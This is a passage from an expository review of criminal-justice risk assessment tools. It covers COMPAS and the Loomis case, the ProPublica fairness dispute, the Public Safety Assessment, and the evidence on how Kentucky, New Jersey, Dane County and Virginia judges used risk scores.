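A tool's designers can earn money from manuals, training and expert testimony, and they have reputations to protect. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, looked for signs that these interests affect research. They pooled 104 samples, totaling 30,165 people, from studies of nine widely used tools, including the LSI-R but not COMPAS.

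In studies that a tool's designer had co-written, the odds that the tool flagged someone who later offended were 6.22 times the odds that it flagged someone who did not. In the other studies, the ratio was 3.08. If a tool flags half of the people who never reoffend, a ratio of 3.08 means that it flags about 75% of those who do, and a ratio of 6.22 means that it flags about 86%.

The finding is less secure than the twofold difference suggests. Designers had worked on only 12 of the 104 samples, and the main analysis counted people rated moderate risk as flagged. When the researchers counted only the high-risk group, they found no clear effect. The effect also became borderline after they adjusted for age, ethnicity and type of offence. However, two earlier reviews that found no such effect were hardly independent, because designers of risk tools had co-written one and supervised the other.

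Singh and his co-authors suggest that the difference may arise because designers train the staff better, test a tool on the kind of people it suits, or leave poor results unpublished. In any of these cases, a county that buys the tool should expect something like the independent result, unless it can match the designers' training and population. None of the 25 studies by a tool's designers or translators disclosed the conflict of interest, although six of the 16 journals concerned asked authors to do so.

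The tool's designers had not worked on any of the 11 LSI-R samples, so a commercial tool can still have a good deal of independent evidence behind it. But that evidence does not show that the tool works equally well for everyone. EPIC (2022), a privacy group, argued in a parole case that a later Level of Service tool predicts poorly for people serving life sentences for crimes they committed as juveniles, and that its developers had shown no sign of considering them. EPIC was writing as an advocate, but its argument raises the familiar problem of using a tool on people unlike those in its construction sample.

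Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a review by Desmarais and colleagues (2021), which found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including COMPAS. For sentencing tools, Fazel and colleagues found AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 in larger studies, and 0.42 to 0.82 when small studies are included. The commercial tools are therefore not clearly better than the free federal parole and Brooklyn bail scales of the 1970s, which had AUCs of about 0.65. Buyers have much less evidence about calibration, which hardly any of the sentencing studies reported.

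*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin Supreme Court decision, cites several outside tests of COMPAS. In a 2007 review for California's prison system, Jennifer Skeem and Jennifer Eno Louden found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending by the state's prisoners. California's own 2010 validation study was more favorable. The score for general reoffending reached 0.70, which the researchers treated as the conventional standard, but the score for violence did not. A 2012 New York State study found that the score for general reoffending worked satisfactorily for people on probation. In 2014 Sheldon Zhang and colleagues predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did, using four facts: gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests.

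### Loomis and the trade secret

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a police officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment, which rated him high risk on all three scales. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or for how long.

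The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement and five of supervision. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process.

He argued mainly that the secrecy of the COMPAS formula violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. Northpointe treated the formula's weights as a trade secret, so he could not check how the company had arrived at his scores. He also objected that COMPAS judged him by the behavior of a group and took his sex into account.

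The state supreme court upheld the sentence unanimously. It pointed out that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could check the 21 questions and answers printed there, such as his 12 earlier arrests. But this only helps a defendant catch wrong answers, such as an incorrect number of arrests, and not a wrong weight or a mistake in the calculation.

The dispute about gender shows how little the participants knew about how COMPAS worked. Loomis believed it might count being male as a risk factor. The state's lawyers said it compared men only with men and women only with women. The court did not establish which was right. It approved the use of gender because men and women reoffend at different rates, and a tool that ignored this would misclassify both.

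The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision in the community would be safe. The judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that contains COMPAS scores must also include a written notice that

1. the company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
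2. the scores identify groups of high-risk people and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual;
3. some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
4. COMPAS compares people with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study in Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
5. its makers developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and did not intend it for sentencing.

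These warnings advise caution but don't specify how far a judge should discount a score. They also did not help Loomis, since the trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the state supreme court accepted this. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court did not understand the tool. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers for both sides how it worked and had received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court had refused without explanation. "The court needed all the help it could get," Abrahamson wrote. She acknowledged that the company had an interest in the outcome, but the court could have allowed for that and still learned from the brief.

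The fourth warning is the most troubling because Wisconsin had agreed to pay for COMPAS from July 2010 and six years later still had no local validation of it. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections had worked on "norming" the tool, which means adjusting the cut-offs to fit local people's scores. Even if norming ensures that a tenth of them score ten, it doesn't show whether those people reoffend more often than the rest.

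### What outsiders learned about the formula

Northpointe published the general form of its formula without the weights. The violence score adds up five parts: age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of breaking the rules of supervision, and problems with work and education. The general reoffending score uses the same two ages, criminal involvement, drug use, and problems with work and education. By Rudin and colleagues' count, the parts other than age draw on only 40 of the 137 questionnaire items that COMPAS collects. The remaining items presumably serve mainly to assess needs.

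According to the company's documents, each extra year of age lowers the score by a fixed amount. Rudin and colleagues tested this with records from Broward County, Florida. They looked for people of each age who had just been arrested for the first time and had no other known risk factors. These people should have the lowest possible score for their age, so if the documents are right, their scores plotted against age should form a straight line.

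The raw score for violence fell with age along a curve. Each extra year lowered it by about 0.21 points at the youngest ages, by 0.07 from about 22 to 35, and by less than 0.03 after 48. Either the documents were wrong or something else about these people varied with age. The researchers could not see the answers to many of the questions, including all those on work and drug use, and they admit that nobody outside the company can confirm their reconstruction.

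They also found people with long criminal records and low scores. Without the formula, they could not tell whether these scores were correct or resulted from typing or record-keeping mistakes. A prisoner with a nine-item parole score from the 1970s could have checked it by hand.

Prisoners have forced Northpointe to disclose more. A group who had committed their crimes as juveniles sued the New York parole board because they did not know whether COMPAS considered how young they were at the time of their crimes. In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected Northpointe's request to keep confidential material from the prisoners' expert, Cynthia Rudin. Criminal Legal News reports that the company wanted to withhold its data and statistical models from her because, the company said, access would "threaten [their] very existence". A court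 can therefore make a company share trade secrets in a lawsuit, but disclosure to one side's expert does not inform other defendants or the public.

### ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's reply

In May 2016, seven weeks before the Loomis ruling, the news organization ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS scores in Broward County. Its reporters matched the scores of thousands of defendants with their later arrests. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend within two years, and a new arrest as reoffending.

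| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of all defendants who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share of those who did not reoffend who had a medium or high score | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate: share of those who reoffended who had a low score | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of those with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasized the two middle rows. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to have had a low score.

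Northpointe replied that the right test was the last row, the share of people with medium or high scores who reoffended. Statisticians call this the positive predictive value, or PPV. A judge who sees such a score wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, and that likelihood was about the same for both groups. On this view, COMPAS treated the groups alike, and the error rates differed because the base rates of reoffending did.

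Both sides described the same data correctly. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova soon drew attention to a formula that shows why a tool can rarely satisfy both of them. Let *p* be the base rate, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. Out of *N* people, *pN* reoffend and the tool flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For every person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives, and dividing the result by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives

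FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose two groups of 1,200 people each have a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 600 | 480 |
| Of these, flagged | 390 | 312 |
| People who do not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
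| Of these, flagged | 260 | 208 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

In both groups, 60% of the people flagged reoffend, and the tool fails to flag 35% of the people who reoffend. The gap between the false positive rates, 43% and 29%, follows from the base rates alone, regardless of which questions the tool uses. All three measures could be equal across the groups only if the tool were perfect or the base rates were equal. A court could equalize the false positive rates by using a different cut-off for each race, but a "high risk" label would then generally mean a different chance of reoffending for each race, and the court would be treating people differently because of their race.

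The gap in Broward County was wider than in this example because COMPAS also missed a larger share of the white defendants who reoffended. If it had missed only 28% of them, the same share as for black defendants, and its PPV had stayed the same, the formula gives a false positive rate of 32% for white defendants instead of 23.5%. Northpointe was right that different base rates make some gap unavoidable, but the size of the gap also depended on the share of reoffenders COMPAS missed in each group.

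Both sides also counted arrests rather than crimes. If the police arrested black residents more readily for the same behaviour, the 51% base rate was too high, and neither side could correct for this with its data.

ProPublica also claimed that black defendants tended to receive higher scores than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar records. Rudin and colleagues dispute this because ProPublica's analysis assumed that the score fell at a constant rate with age. When they allowed for the curve they had found, they saw no clear sign that the score depended on race. The difference in error rates between black and white defendants does not depend on that assumption, so it remains. The researchers also found that a rule using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard.

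### Dependence or capture

Vendor capture would mean that the seller controls the evidence about its tool or that its buyers cannot easily leave. The contracts show considerable dependence. Wisconsin has paid for COMPAS for about 15 years and New York has used it since 1998, but satisfied customers also stay for a long time. Any agency would find it expensive to replace the software that holds its case files, whether or not that software produced risk scores. Showing that buyers are captured would require an agency that wanted to leave and could not, and neither state's record contains such a case. The judge in the Rayner case noted that New York law requires the parole board to use a risk assessment, but not necessarily COMPAS.

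The sums are also modest for a state. The New York State Comptroller lists a ten-year contract for COMPAS software worth $3,115,906, or about $312,000 a year. It is hard to argue from this that the company was exploiting a locked-in customer, though such a low price may also give officials little reason to look for something better.

New York depends on the company more than a customer ordinarily depends on a supplier, because the state does not own the changes the company made for it and a new supplier could not reproduce the old scores without the secret formula. If the state switched suppliers, officials would have trouble telling whether a lower score meant that a prisoner's risk had fallen or that the scale had changed.

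The charge that companies captured the evidence about their tools applies only partly to COMPAS and hardly at all to the LSI-R. California and New York both tested COMPAS themselves, and California published an unfavorable review. The company has been much better at controlling what the public knows about the formula than what it knows about how well the scores predict. New York's prison system, a customer, held 326 pages of records about how its version worked and joined the company in arguing that they should stay secret.

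Rayner also told the court that nobody had published a validation of the version New York's parole board uses, although state rules call for a periodically validated tool. Trade secrecy does not explain that gap, or the missing validation in Wisconsin. Both states could have checked whether high scorers reoffend more often by comparing scores with later arrests, which does not require knowing the formula's weights.

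## The Public Safety Assessment, a free tool built by a foundation

In 2013 the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (now Arnold Ventures), set up by the billionaire John Arnold and his wife Laura, created the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool that avoided the main complaints about COMPAS. The PSA has no licence fee and needs no interview. The foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) publishes the tool's nine factors and their weights, and the factors do not include race, ethnicity or geography. *Pretrial Assessments*, from the national association of pretrial agencies (NAPSA), recommends transparent, not-for-profit tools of this kind. Good Morning America reported that more than 50 jurisdictions had adopted the PSA.

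The researchers who built the assessment started with 1,515,051 cases and 960 possible risk factors, according to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*. They kept the 746,525 in which a court had released the defendant at some point before trial. This was far more data than Vera had in the 1960s, when it set its weights with two or three failures a year to learn from. But it still left out everyone the courts had held until trial.

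The nine factors feed three separate predictions, as Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* sets out.

| Factor | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | | Yes | Only if 20 or younger with a violent charge |
| Violent current charge | | | Yes |
| Another charge pending | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
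| Earlier felony conviction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier violent conviction | | Yes | Yes |
| Missed court date in the past two years | Yes | Yes | |
| Missed court date before that | Yes | | |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | | Yes | |

Software converts the points into one score for missed court dates and another for new arrests, each from one to six, with six the highest risk. For violence, the judge sees only whether the defendant is flagged. The separate scores let a judge distinguish a defendant who is likely to miss court from one who is likely to be arrested again, which Virginia's combined score did not.

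The table includes nothing about a defendant's job, home or family, which Vera's law students had spent their mornings checking. Staff can calculate the score from criminal records without meeting the defendant. This saves time and leaves little room for an interviewer's opinion. The drawback is that the score depends almost entirely on what police and courts have recorded, so it doesn't change if a defendant has found steady work since his last arrest.

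### From a score to a recommendation

Before a county starts using the PSA, its officials must write a grid that matches the scores to suggested conditions of release, because a score of four, for example, doesn't by itself indicate whether a judge should release someone. The foundation's supporters now call this grid the Release Conditions Matrix, and used to call it the Decision Making Framework. According to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the grid combines the scores with local policies and values, state law, and whatever supervision the county can provide.

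For a defendant who scores four for new arrests, the recommendation might be release with monthly visits to an officer under one county's grid and money bail under its neighbour's, although both counties accept the same prediction. The federal parole board had based its grid on its own past decisions, but a county that wants to change what its judges do can write a grid that departs from their past decisions. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness* stresses that judges may make any decision the law allows, whatever the grid's recommendation.

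The effect of a risk score depends heavily on the cut-off officials choose. In 2011, when Kentucky still used its own 0-to-24 scale, the legislature recommended release without money bail for everyone who scored below 14. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that this covered 90% of cases, while judges had been granting such release in 32%. A cut-off of four would have matched the judges' existing rate, and a cut-off of two would have meant recommending release less often than they already granted it.

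### What a simulation promised

The strongest evidence that an algorithm could improve on judges came from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in 2018. They trained a machine-learning model on New York bail cases and simulated what would have happened if it had made the decisions. The model could have cut crime, which here meant mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more crime. It could have done either while also reducing racial disparities.

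Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the mistakes that left judges so much room for improvement. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from every level of risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offenses and treat low-risk people accused of serious ones harshly. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than them, presumably because it copied their general approach without their inconsistency.

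The simulation rested on three main assumptions. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that judges were trying to prevent only the outcomes the model predicted, which was reasonable because New York law limited judges to a narrow question at bail. They used the differences between strict and lenient judges to infer how jailed defendants would have behaved. They also let the model decide every case, with no judge to overrule it.

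Ashesh Rambachan later analyzed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges wanted. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, and that replacing only those mistaken decisions with a model's was a clear improvement. Whether to replace all the decisions depended on how much crime one would accept to keep a person out of jail. The simulated model was also much more complex than the PSA, and no court has let a model make the final decision. The 24.7% and 41.9% are therefore better read as the most a tool might achieve than as a forecast for any county.

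### Kentucky after 2011

Kentucky judges had been able to see risk scores since the 1970s but often didn't use them. The 2011 law required them to consider the score and made immediate release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed only had to give a reason, and saying "flight risk" to a court employee on the phone was enough.

If judges had always followed the default, the share of these defendants released before trial would have risen from 63% to 100%. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that it rose to 67%, then fell below its level before the law within a couple of years. The median judge released 37% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but some judges released more than 70% and others almost none. A comparison over time cannot rule out that something else lowered release rates in later years, but its effect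 would have had to be very large to hide a rise of 37 points.

Bail conditions changed more than the number of people in jail. The Intercept (2020) cites an earlier study by Megan Stevenson, in which release without bail rose by 13 percentage points but lost more than half of that gain by early 2016, by which time Kentucky had switched to the PSA. The 13-point rise and the four-point rise are compatible if many of the defendants released without bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home.

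Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, wanted to know whether judges had responded to the prediction or to the recommendation. Kentucky calculated risk the same way from March 2011 to June 2013, but from June 2011 the legislature recommended leniency for scores below 14 and made no recommendation for higher ones. Albright compared the change in the two groups across about 131,000 cases. The rate of release without money bail rose by around 15 percentage points more in the group with the recommendation, an increase of about half.

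Some judges had probably ignored the scores before the law made them look, so part of the increase could have come from new information. In a later version of the paper, Albright (2025) estimates that judges had already used the risk levels in about 80% of cases, and that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off. Release without money bail also rose by about 15 points for people charged with a misdemeanor who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a score to see that these people were low risk, which also suggests that the recommendation itself had an effect.

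Albright argues that the legislature took some of the blame. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could say that the law had recommended release. Parole boards in the 1930s had feared that a written score would make criticism worse, but the legislature's recommendation seems to have reduced it, at least for a while. Albright did not measure blame directly, but it is hard to think of another reason judges would suddenly trust people they already knew to be low risk.

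The gains went disproportionately to white defendants. The recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants, although the two groups had received similar treatment at these risk levels before the law. Black defendants had higher scores on average, so they would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to be released without money bail even if every judge had followed the recommendation, but the actual gap was 9.3 points.

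Most of the difference came from which judges followed the recommendation. When Albright allowed each judge to respond to the law differently, the racial difference in its effect shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges whose share of Black defendants was ten points higher responded about four points less. A judge in a county with many Black defendants could therefore treat Black and white defendants alike and still contribute to the statewide gap by ignoring the recommendation for everyone. The scale and the cut-off did not cause this gap, and an audit of the score alone would have missed it.

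### New Jersey's reform

New Jersey adopted the PSA as part of a much larger change that took effect on 1 January 2017. Arnold Ventures says a state committee had also recommended supervision for people awaiting trial at home, faster trials, and a constitutional amendment to let judges hold dangerous defendants without bail. The state nearly abolished money bail at the same time.

The research organization MDRC published its first assessment in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Anderson, Redcross and colleagues, 2019). In New Jersey, the number of people who spent ten or more days in jail fell by a third, according to Law360's *NJ Bail Reform Sees Strides Despite Growing Pains*. This is a far larger effect than Kentucky's.

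The PSA's own contribution is much harder to determine. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ bail reform showing early signs of success, report finds* says arrests dropped by 12.5%, mostly for the least serious charges, while police issued many more summonses. An officer who issues a summons keeps that person out of jail before any court calculates a score. Ending money bail also helps people who cannot pay, whatever their risk. The whole state adopted the changes at once, so there is no comparison group of New Jersey counties that got the other reforms without the PSA.

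Arnold Ventures' *The Facts on New Jersey Bail Reform* credits the reforms with a 20% fall in the pretrial jail population between 2015 and 2022. That period starts two years before the reforms and includes the pandemic, so the figure is weaker evidence than the MDRC results.

Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges' incentives explain part of the contrast with Kentucky. Voters elect Kentucky's judges and may punish one who releases the wrong person. New Jersey's governor appoints judges, and two governors in a row supported the reform. This fits Albright's explanation, but the two states differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm it.

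### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, only the tool changed, which was not possible in New Jersey. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab randomly selected half of first court hearings in which the court commissioner and the lawyers on both sides would see the PSA scores and the recommendation from the county's grid. In the other hearings, none of them saw either. The commissioner then chose between a signature bond, which requires no payment for release, and cash bail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe this as the first randomized field trial of how such a tool affects judicial decisions.

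The scores did influence the commissioners. Danser and colleagues report these decisions for defendants who scored five out of six for new criminal activity.

| Decision | PSA available | PSA not available |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

The tool made the commissioners harsher toward these defendants, mainly by leading them to require small amounts of cash bail instead of signature bonds. Defendants with low scores tended to get more lenient decisions. But the rate of new criminal activity before the case ended did not differ significantly, at 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% of those without it. Nor were there significant differences in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or the measures of racial fairness.

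Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the sample at 1,891 cases. With half in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about four points in either direction, so the researchers could have missed a small benefit. They would probably have noticed a reduction of a quarter, like the one in the New York simulation, because it would have lowered the 27% by nearly seven points.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA did not distinguish well between high-risk and low-risk defendants in Dane County, where released people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Selection may explain some of that similarity, if commissioners kept the riskiest high scorers in jail. The other is that the type of bail hardly affected how defendants behaved. The researchers estimated that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature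 bond but not on cash bail. The rest would do the same either way, so even a perfect forecast would have helped the commissioners very little.

The county decided to give a score to all eligible defendants in custody without waiting for the researchers' results. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced in December 2019 that the change would take effect in January 2020. The researchers' summary is dated January 2024.

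### Why judges depart from the recommendation

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi concluded that the tools have had modest effects at most. Some evidence is more favorable, but most of it comes from weak studies. In 2019 Jodi Viljoen and other researchers pooled 22 observational studies and found that the odds of incarceration with a tool were 0.63 times the odds without one. If courts jailed 40% of people without a tool, they would jail about 30% with one. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the reviewers rated the strength of the evidence as low.

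The conclusion is convincing for scores that judges receive as advice, but less so for recommendations backed by a legislature, because Kentucky's recommendations raised lenient decisions by about half in their first two years. Even there, the effect on whether defendants stayed in jail, the outcome that matters most to them, was small and temporary.

Disappointed supporters of the tools can blame judges for ignoring good advice. *Judging Risk*, by the law professors Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, cites a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from release recommendations up to 66% of the time. Kleinberg's results suggest that many such departures are mistakes, but sometimes the judge may know something the score leaves out.

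Victoria Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some beat the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm often jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial. In Dane County, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the PSA's recommendations with the decisions commissioners made without it. The recommendations had a higher error rate than the commissioners' decisions and would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on more people.

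The better judges seem to use additional information that has predictive value, unlike the additional information the worse judges use. These results therefore don't support a general rule that judges should follow the score, or that they should trust their own judgment. A court could identify the better judges by keeping the records that Glaser proposed for parole boards.

Fear of blame explains the behavior of Kentucky's judges better than good or bad judgment does. If they had demanded money from obviously low-risk people because they knew something the score left out, a recommendation from the legislature should not have changed their minds. A score alone may not relieve that fear. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) notes that a score that misrepresents a person's risk can also damage the standing of the judge who used it.

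### What the foundation's money changed

A defendant can check a PSA score by hand, and a county can change suppliers without losing the formula. These are advantages over COMPAS, and they answer most of the complaint Eric Loomis took to court in Wisconsin. Running the tool still costs money. The readiness guide tells counties to automate the scoring, but says some cannot alter their computer systems because private vendors own them or charge too much for changes. Counties that need outside help can get a list of software companies licensed by Arnold Ventures.

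The foundation also kept some control over how courts use the tool. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022), counties must follow Arnold Ventures' terms of use and score only the nine factors, using the official definitions. These rules make results from different places easier to compare, but a county that finds a better predictor in its own records cannot simply add it.

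Arnold Ventures has funded much of the research on the PSA. It paid for the MDRC evaluation in New Jersey, and *Public safety assessment*, a validation by Matthew DeMichele and colleagues, lists a grant from the foundation. Arnold Ventures also supports Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which helps counties adopt the tool and keeps a list of studies about it. Dane County's *Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* (2018) describes the Wisconsin project as a collaboration with the foundation and the Harvard lab.

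A foundation doesn't profit from a good result, but it has a reputation and a programme to protect, so the concerns about research by a tool's designers apply here too. The evidence so far suggests that Arnold money has not bought favorable findings. Stevenson, whose work on Kentucky did much to lower expectations, has also received research funding from the foundation, and the Dane County researchers reported plainly that the tool "simply had no effect". Although COMPAS has been in use for longer, none of the outside tests of it described earlier was a randomized trial of its effect on decisions.

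Courts still use the PSA despite disappointing results. The readiness guide, still online in 2026, lists Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah among the PSA's users, along with cities such as Chicago, Houston and Phoenix. Some counties continue to test it. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) compares the scores with local outcomes in South Dakota and examines results by race and gender. Wisconsin had not done as much for COMPAS when the Loomis case was decided. To learn whether the scores also improve decisions, Pennington County would have to withhold them in some hearings, as Dane County did.

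## Scores required by statute in Virginia, Pennsylvania and federal prisons

Kentucky's 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score that the state already had, while Virginia, Pennsylvania and Congress ordered officials to build new tools. Virginia and Pennsylvania wanted judges to send fewer low-risk people to prison but let them disregard the tool's advice. Congress tied federal prisoners' early-release credits directly to the score and required the government to retest the tool every year.

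### Virginia's target of 25%

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole, required people to serve at least 85% of their sentences, and lengthened sentences for violent crime. These changes would require more prison beds, and legislators hoped to free some by diverting nonviolent offenders. Section 17.1-803 of the Code of Virginia directs the state's sentencing commission to develop a risk assessment tool and to determine whether it is feasible, with due regard for public safety, to place 25% of certain felons in alternatives to incarceration. The 25% was a goal for the commission and did not bind judges.

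Pilot courts began using the tool in 1997, according to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), and the rest of the state followed in July 2002 for felony drug, larceny and fraud cases. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes how the tool worked. The commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders to find out who would be convicted of another felony within three years. The score counted age, sex, employment, marital status, the current charge and the criminal record. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more earlier adult incarcerations added only nine.

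The commission set the cut-off to select the lowest-risk quarter of offenders. In its *Budget Bill* (2004), the Virginia General Assembly directed the commission to find out whether it could adjust the tool to recommend more low-risk people for alternatives. The cut-off rose by three points that July.

A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the worksheet and, if the defendant scores below the cut-off, ticks a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", just beneath the sentence recommended by the state's guidelines. The alternative can be probation or a shorter term in jail for someone facing more than a year in prison, and it means no incarceration for someone facing jail.

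Virginia's guidelines are voluntary, but a judge who sentences outside the recommended range must give written reasons. When the box is ticked, the range widens to include the alternative but still contains the original prison term. A judge can therefore send a low-risk person to prison without explaining why. This is a much weaker check than the one federal parole examiners faced in the 1970s.

### How judges used the box

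Stevenson and Doleac first compared defendants who scored just below the cut-off with those who scored just above it. The two groups were nearly identical except for the recommendation. Defendants who just qualified for it were six percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges, and the prosecutors who negotiated many of the sentences, were clearly taking the recommendation into account. But judges diverted only 44% of the people the tool recommended for diversion, and they also diverted 16% of those it did not recommend.

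The researchers measured the overall effect by comparing defendants who were eligible for scoring with those who were not, before and after 2002. They found no change in how often judges incarcerated eligible defendants or for how long. Judges had become more lenient toward people with the box and harsher toward people without it.

These changes can cancel out. Suppose, for example, that 25 of 100 defendants have low scores. Before the tool, judges diverted eight of these 25 and 15 of the other 75, for a total of 23. With the tool, they divert 11 of the 25 (44%) and 12 of the 75 (16%), which is also 23. The commission had designed the tool only to recommend leniency, but judges evidently took an empty box as a reason to be harsher.

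The researchers found no robust evidence that crime fell, although moving prison terms from low-risk to high-risk people should at least have reduced it. By their main measure, new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point. Some other measures suggested a small decline in new charges over five to seven years, but sentences in that sample may also have become slightly longer, which would reduce crime whether or not judges had chosen the right people. The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), reports no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

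The researchers found no sign that incarceration had made high-risk people more likely to offend, an effect that could have cancelled the benefit of locking them up. People just above the cut-off were more likely to be incarcerated than people just below it, and eight percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years.

A better explanation is that the tool didn't predict well. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) gives it an AUC of 0.579, not much better than guessing. Their own machine-learning model reached only 0.591, so a more complex formula would hardly have helped. The federal parole score and the Brooklyn bail scale of the 1970s both did better, at about 0.65, but they covered a wider range of people. Virginia scored only nonviolent defendants already facing incarceration, and people who resemble one another are harder to rank.

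### Youth, race and the judges' own aims

Judges also disagreed with the tool about young people. Among defendants with the same score and recommended sentence, those under 23 were six or seven percentage points more likely to be diverted than older ones. Youth predicts reoffending, but many judges consider it a reason for mercy because they see young people as more impulsive and less to blame. The United States Sentencing Commission had left age out of its criminal history category on policy grounds, and Virginia's judges partly offset its effect case by case.

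The tool still hurt young defendants. After its adoption, their chance of incarceration rose by four percentage points relative to that of older defendants. In a simulation in which judges always followed the tool, it rose by 15 points. The 2024 version concludes that always following the tool would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. To get the overall reduction, a legislature would have had to accept those longer sentences or give age less weight, which would have further weakened an already weak tool.

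The findings on race are less certain. Among defendants for whom the guidelines recommended prison, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to get a low-risk rating than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. Earlier incarceration, employment, sex and marital status contributed most to the gap. Yet the study found no change in racial disparities statewide, presumably because judges had already been sentencing Black defendants more harshly. It could not rule out an increase of up to 12% in the relative length of Black defendants' sentences.

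In the courts that seemed to respond most to the tool, the relative increase was about 17%. Black defendants' higher scores explain part of this increase. Judges were also more lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward Black defendants with the same scores. The researchers call the result a red flag but hesitate to generalize from it, because judges who respond more to the tool may differ from other judges in other ways.

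Yi-Jen Ho, a business professor at Tulane, reached a more favorable conclusion from more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that a recommendation raised the likelihood of avoiding incarceration by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. This is consistent with Stevenson and Doleac, who also found that the recommendation helped people who received it, but argued that other defendants lost as much as these people gained.

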